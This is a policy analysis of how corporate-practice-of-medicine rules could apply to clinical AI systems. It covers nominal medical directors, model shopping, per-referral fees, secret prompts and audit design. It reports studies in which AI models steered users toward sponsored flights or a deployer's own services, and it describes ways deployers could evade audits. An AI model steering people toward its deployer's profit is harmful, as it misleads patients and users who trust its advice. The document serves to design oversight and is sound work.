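| Nominal owner | Medical director with no power over the configuration | An independent clinician approves changes that raise revenue | Log of approvals and refusals; the director's contract | A director may approve everything to keep the job |
| Right to replace the owner | Swapping models until one gives the wanted answers | Choosing a model counts as configuring | Test results for the rejected models | Several models may be medically defensible |
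| Percentage fee | Payment per referral, scan or renewal | The ban covers everyone who can configure the system | Contracts and invoices, compared with the dates of changes | A company that owns the scanner needs no such payment |
| Control of equipment and schedules | Control of sources, alert thresholds and session length | Broad definition of "configure" | The same test patients, run on different settings | Ordinary economies can look like skimping |
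| Silencing clauses | Secret prompts | Confidential inspection; protection for employees who report | Stored prompts with dates and authors | Someone has to know there is a reason to look |

### A medical director in name only

The nominal owner is the easiest of these workarounds to copy, because the Cicero act requires a medical director but gives that person no veto over commercial instructions. The Cicero Institute's January text also lets the medical director serve as the "designated responsible official", who receives legal papers and certifies the company's filings. A company could therefore leave clinical oversight to whoever handles its compliance paperwork.

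The direct extension requires more, because a clinician whose pay doesn't depend on the result could have to approve a change that raises revenue. That won't help much if the company can dismiss the clinician for refusing. Oregon faced the same weakness with nominal owners, and according to DLA Piper, its law effectively stops them from also working for the management company. A similar ban would be awkward here because somebody has to employ the medical director. But a statute could bar the company from dismissing a director for refusing a change, and require it to tell the regulator whenever it removes a director and why.

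An enforcer would start with the record of what the director approved. DLA Piper advises practices to document the decisions their licensed professionals make, for instance through a clinical governance committee, as evidence of compliance. This is sensible, but a company could do it and still have a figurehead as director. If a director approved all 400 changes in a year, the log would look the same whether the changes were good or nobody had read them. North Carolina's investigator learned a lot when a nominal owner needed directions to his own practice. An enforcer could do a similar check by asking the director to open the system's configuration and explain the last few changes.

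The California Assembly's *AB 1979* (2026), as amended in April, would forbid clinics and other health facilities to base a clinical decision solely on the output of decision-support software. A licensed professional would have to use independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output. This would catch some bad advice, but it is poorly suited to catching steering by the company. The reviewer sees a recommendation for one patient, not the instruction behind it, so a scan at the company's own centre may look perfectly reasonable.

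### Shopping for a model

A deployer that can replace its model has little need to write instructions, just as a management company that can replace a practice's owner has little need to give orders. The deployer would have many models to choose from, and they can behave very differently. In some of the flight tests by Maier and colleagues, users asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The open model granite-4.0-micro brought up a sponsored alternative in 8% of those trials, and Qwen3.6-35B, another open model, did so in 95%.

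Suppose a clinic chain runs five models on the same 1,000 invented patients with knee pain, and they recommend 310, 330, 350, 420 and 520 scans. All five pass the safety tests, and the chain picks the one that recommended 520. An auditor who later examined the service would find nothing wrong with the prompt. The best evidence of steering would be the other four models' results, which the chain threw away.

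The Cicero act would not preserve those results, because it requires a copy of every version "deployed in production", and the rejected models were never deployed. The direct extension has the same gap, since it requires the deployer to keep every version of its own system, which doesn't include models it never used. One more sentence would fix this by requiring deployers to keep the results of any comparison they used to choose a model, along with the reason for the choice.

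The Cicero act has a provision that could slow repeated model swapping. Under ALEC's draft, as in the January text, a licensed service may act only in line with the technical specifications, training data and intended use that the company submitted to the regulator. A company that replaced its model would probably have to make a new submission. But this is a check on competence, which a model could pass by reading scans correctly even if it recommends too many of them.

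Even complete records would not settle whether the scans were medically justified. If the model with 520 scans finds torn ligaments that the others miss, the chain made a good medical choice that was also profitable. To show otherwise, the state would need doctors to review the patients on whom the models disagreed.

### Payments, settings and secrets

A percentage fee gives a management company a financial stake in every scan, even if the fee agreement never mentions scans. The software equivalent is a supplier that charges a clinic for each referral or booking. If the supplier earns $15 per booked scan and also controls the model's settings, the clinic can end up with a self-serving system even if it never wrote an instruction to that effect. The direct extension covers this because it treats everyone who can in practice configure the system as a deployer. Contracts and invoices would prove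 the payment, and an enforcer could check whether the settings changed soon after the payment terms did.

A state could also ban payment by volume. The January text of the Cicero Institute's act comes close to this for state health programmes, which may pay a separate fee for each service only if the payer and the regulator jointly find the alternatives impractical and publish their reasons. But a company that owns the scanner profits from the scan itself, so a rule about how it charges for its AI would leave most of the incentive in place.

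Schedules also have an AI equivalent, because a deployer decides how long its system may spend with each patient. The deployer might end every consultation after eight exchanges and have the system suggest a clinic visit if it is still unsure. A limit too short for a proper history would send more paying patients to the clinic, while the company would record it as a way to control computing costs.

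The direct extension's definition of "configure" omits session length. Lists of forbidden subjects tend to have gaps like this, so the definition should end with "or any other setting that affects the advice".

An enforcer could investigate session length fairly easily by running the same test patients with limits of eight and twenty exchanges and comparing the advice. It would be harder to say how much worse the advice must be before saving money becomes disloyal, since every service has to end sessions at some point. The federal court in *Garcia* worried about the same boundary between budgets and care, which is no easier to draw for software.

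Keeping prompts secret has the same effect as silencing clauses, and is possibly more effective. A non-disparagement clause stops a doctor from describing what she has seen, whereas most clinicians and patients never see the prompt. The few engineers and managers who do may have signed confidentiality agreements. Protecting employees who report would help, and a stored prompt with a date and an author is better evidence than anyone's memory.

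Someone still has to ask for the prompt. Some states review large health care transactions, and DLA Piper notes that these reviews can give regulators access to management contracts and financial statements. A state could similarly require deployers to file their prompts and a list of their affiliates, without waiting for a complaint. Deployers would have to file regularly, because they could change a prompt the day after filing it.

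### Does the power to edit a prompt count as control?

The California Attorney General argued in *Art Center* that a reserved right to control counts as control. If that argument applied to software, most of this investigation would be unnecessary.

Applied literally, though, the argument would mean that every lay deployer violates the law from launch, even with a faultless prompt, because the power to edit the prompt is a right to control the system's advice.

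To comply, a company would then have to give up the power to correct its system or switch it off, which would be dangerous. It could instead get around the protection by handing the prompt to a professional corporation owned by a cooperative doctor, who would be an owner in name only, as under the older rule.

The literal version fails because reserved power matters when it can influence people without being used. An owner who knows that the company can take away her practice may keep visits short without being told. An unwritten instruction has no comparable effect on a model, so a deployer that wants different advice has to change something, and the change can leave a record.

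But the people around the model can feel that pressure. A medical director who approves a company's prompts knows that the company can dismiss them. The Attorney General's argument applies to the director about as well as it does to a nominal owner. A sensible law would therefore count the right to dismiss the director at will as control, even if the company never used it, but would count control over the software only if the deployer had used it.

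A rule for the software could follow the narrower reading of *Art Center* by Watkins and colleagues, which focuses on how the company used its power. A deployer would break the law if it made, or knowingly kept, a setting that moved advice towards its own financial interest and left patients worse off, unless it could show a genuine clinical, legal or security reason recorded at the time.

A hospital that tells its system to send patients with crushing chest pain to an emergency department would pass, even if the hospital owns the department, because patients are better off. A chain that raised the share of knee-pain patients sent for scans from 45% to 60% would fail if doctors judged the extra scans needless and the chain had no good reason on record. A company that could rewrite its system's prompt but never used the prompt to steer patients would have done nothing wrong.

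This narrower test is harder to enforce than the Attorney General's because it requires test results, prices and medical opinion, while his requires only a contract. It is also not certain that the courts will accept his test.

Legislators should still prepare for courts to hold that any reserved control violates the corporate practice rule. If a state had simply added "clinical AI systems" to the list of things that rule protects, such a ruling would accidentally ban every lay deployer. A statute that set out the AI test in full would avoid this.

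### Is software easier to police than a doctor?

In one respect, the protection would clearly be easier to enforce than the older rule. An enforcer can rerun an AI system as often as necessary to test whether the company's influence changed its recommendations. No such test exists for a doctor, who may not know herself whether she would have ordered the same scans without pressure from her employer.

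An auditor could also run enough tests on software to detect small changes in its recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in scans from 45% to 60% of patients, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor would need about 170 test patients for each version. A rise from 45% to 47% would take nearly 10,000 for each, which is feasible with software but not with doctors. Testing for so small a rise would be worthwhile, because two percentage points in a service with a million knee patients is 20,000 extra scans.

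Replay works only if the system hasn't changed. The original flight study's figures imply that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, they got 45%. They think the most likely explanation is that the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions of the model and that safety training between the tests had lowered the rate. A clinic chain that built its service on such a model could keep every prompt and still be unable to show what its system would have told a patient six months earlier. A replay might therefore lead to the company being wrongly cleared or wrongly blamed for steering patients.

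Bias from training is harder to find than a bad instruction, especially if the developer introduced it. In that case, there may be no unbiased version of the model to compare it with, and the deployer may not know about the bias. The auditor would have to compare the advice with clinical guidelines or the views of a panel of doctors, who will sometimes disagree. An investigator usually can't test a doctor's unspoken reasons even this well, but the results would be much less convincing evidence than a sentence in a prompt.

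On the other hand, an AI system can't sue or resign, as the emergency doctors in Eugene could. Patients are poorly placed to take over that role because each sees only one case, so a patient sent for a scan can't tell that the system sends nearly everyone.

Competitors might notice. An independent imaging centre that lost a third of its referrals after a chain launched its AI service would have money at stake and know the local market. A rival brought the suit against Envision, and the case drew out allegations about staffing and billing that no patient could have made. Neither proposal expressly lets competitors sue. Giving them that right would bring some self-interested lawsuits, so a state might let competitors seek only court orders and leave damages to patients.

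### Who would run the audits?

Researchers can measure steering when they control both versions of a system. The Mount Sinai team, for example, inserted the drug adverts themselves. Someone auditing a live service doesn't know whether there is any steering, or where. Lin and colleagues audited real commercial products, but they had to rely on leaked or disclosed prompts.

The protection depends heavily on what auditors can access. An auditor who can only pose as a patient may be able to show that a service favours its owner's imaging centre, but needs the prompts, settings and earlier versions to find out why. A company is unlikely to hand these over voluntarily.

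Coding faults like those in the flight experiments are one source of error in audits, and unreliable AI judges are another. Maier and colleagues report that the best AI judges agree with human raters fairly well on factual questions (about 0.65 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement) but fall below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. An AI judge could probably be trusted to record which imaging centre a system recommended, but doctors would need to judge whether the system described exercise unfairly, and their time is expensive. Maier and colleagues stored every reply alongside its classification so that others could check the results without running the tests again. A regulator should do the same, because a company facing a fine will want to check the results.

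On paper, the Cicero act gives the regulator enough power to investigate complaints, subpoena testimony and documents, and audit referral patterns. But the regulator may not have enough staff to use that power. The Cicero Institute's January text required the new board to conduct or commission audits for safety and bias, and suggested $500,000 to set up and run the board until fees covered its costs. Three specialists at $150,000 each would use up most of that in a year. In ALEC's draft, the board only advises on auditing standards, and the legislature "may" provide start-up money, but the draft suggests no amount.

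The act's deadlines would put more pressure on a small office. Under the Cicero Institute's August version, the regulator has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the application needs a full ethics review. If it misses the deadline, it must automatically issue a provisional licence, lasting up to 90 days, once the company swears that it meets the minimum requirements. A small office would probably put its staff on applications and leave the audits for later. Other agencies might not make up for the delayed audits, because the January text bars other state licensing boards from restricting the lawful use of a licensed AI service.

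The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, also certifies their responsible use of AI. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the programme assesses an organisation's governance and does not evaluate individual AI products, so a hospital could earn the certificate and still use a system that a supplier had slanted. At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would have third-party auditors check developers' plans for catastrophic risks, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Those audits would not cover problems such as overpriced knee scans.

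A state could make large deployers pay for the audits, as Aspen Dental must pay for its monitor. Small clinics might need the state to share the cost. The state would choose the auditor, and the company would have to let the auditor send test patients through the same service real patients use. Aspen's monitor is a dentist, which suits an inquiry into bonuses and appointment lengths, but an audit of clinical AI would need an engineer as well as a doctor.
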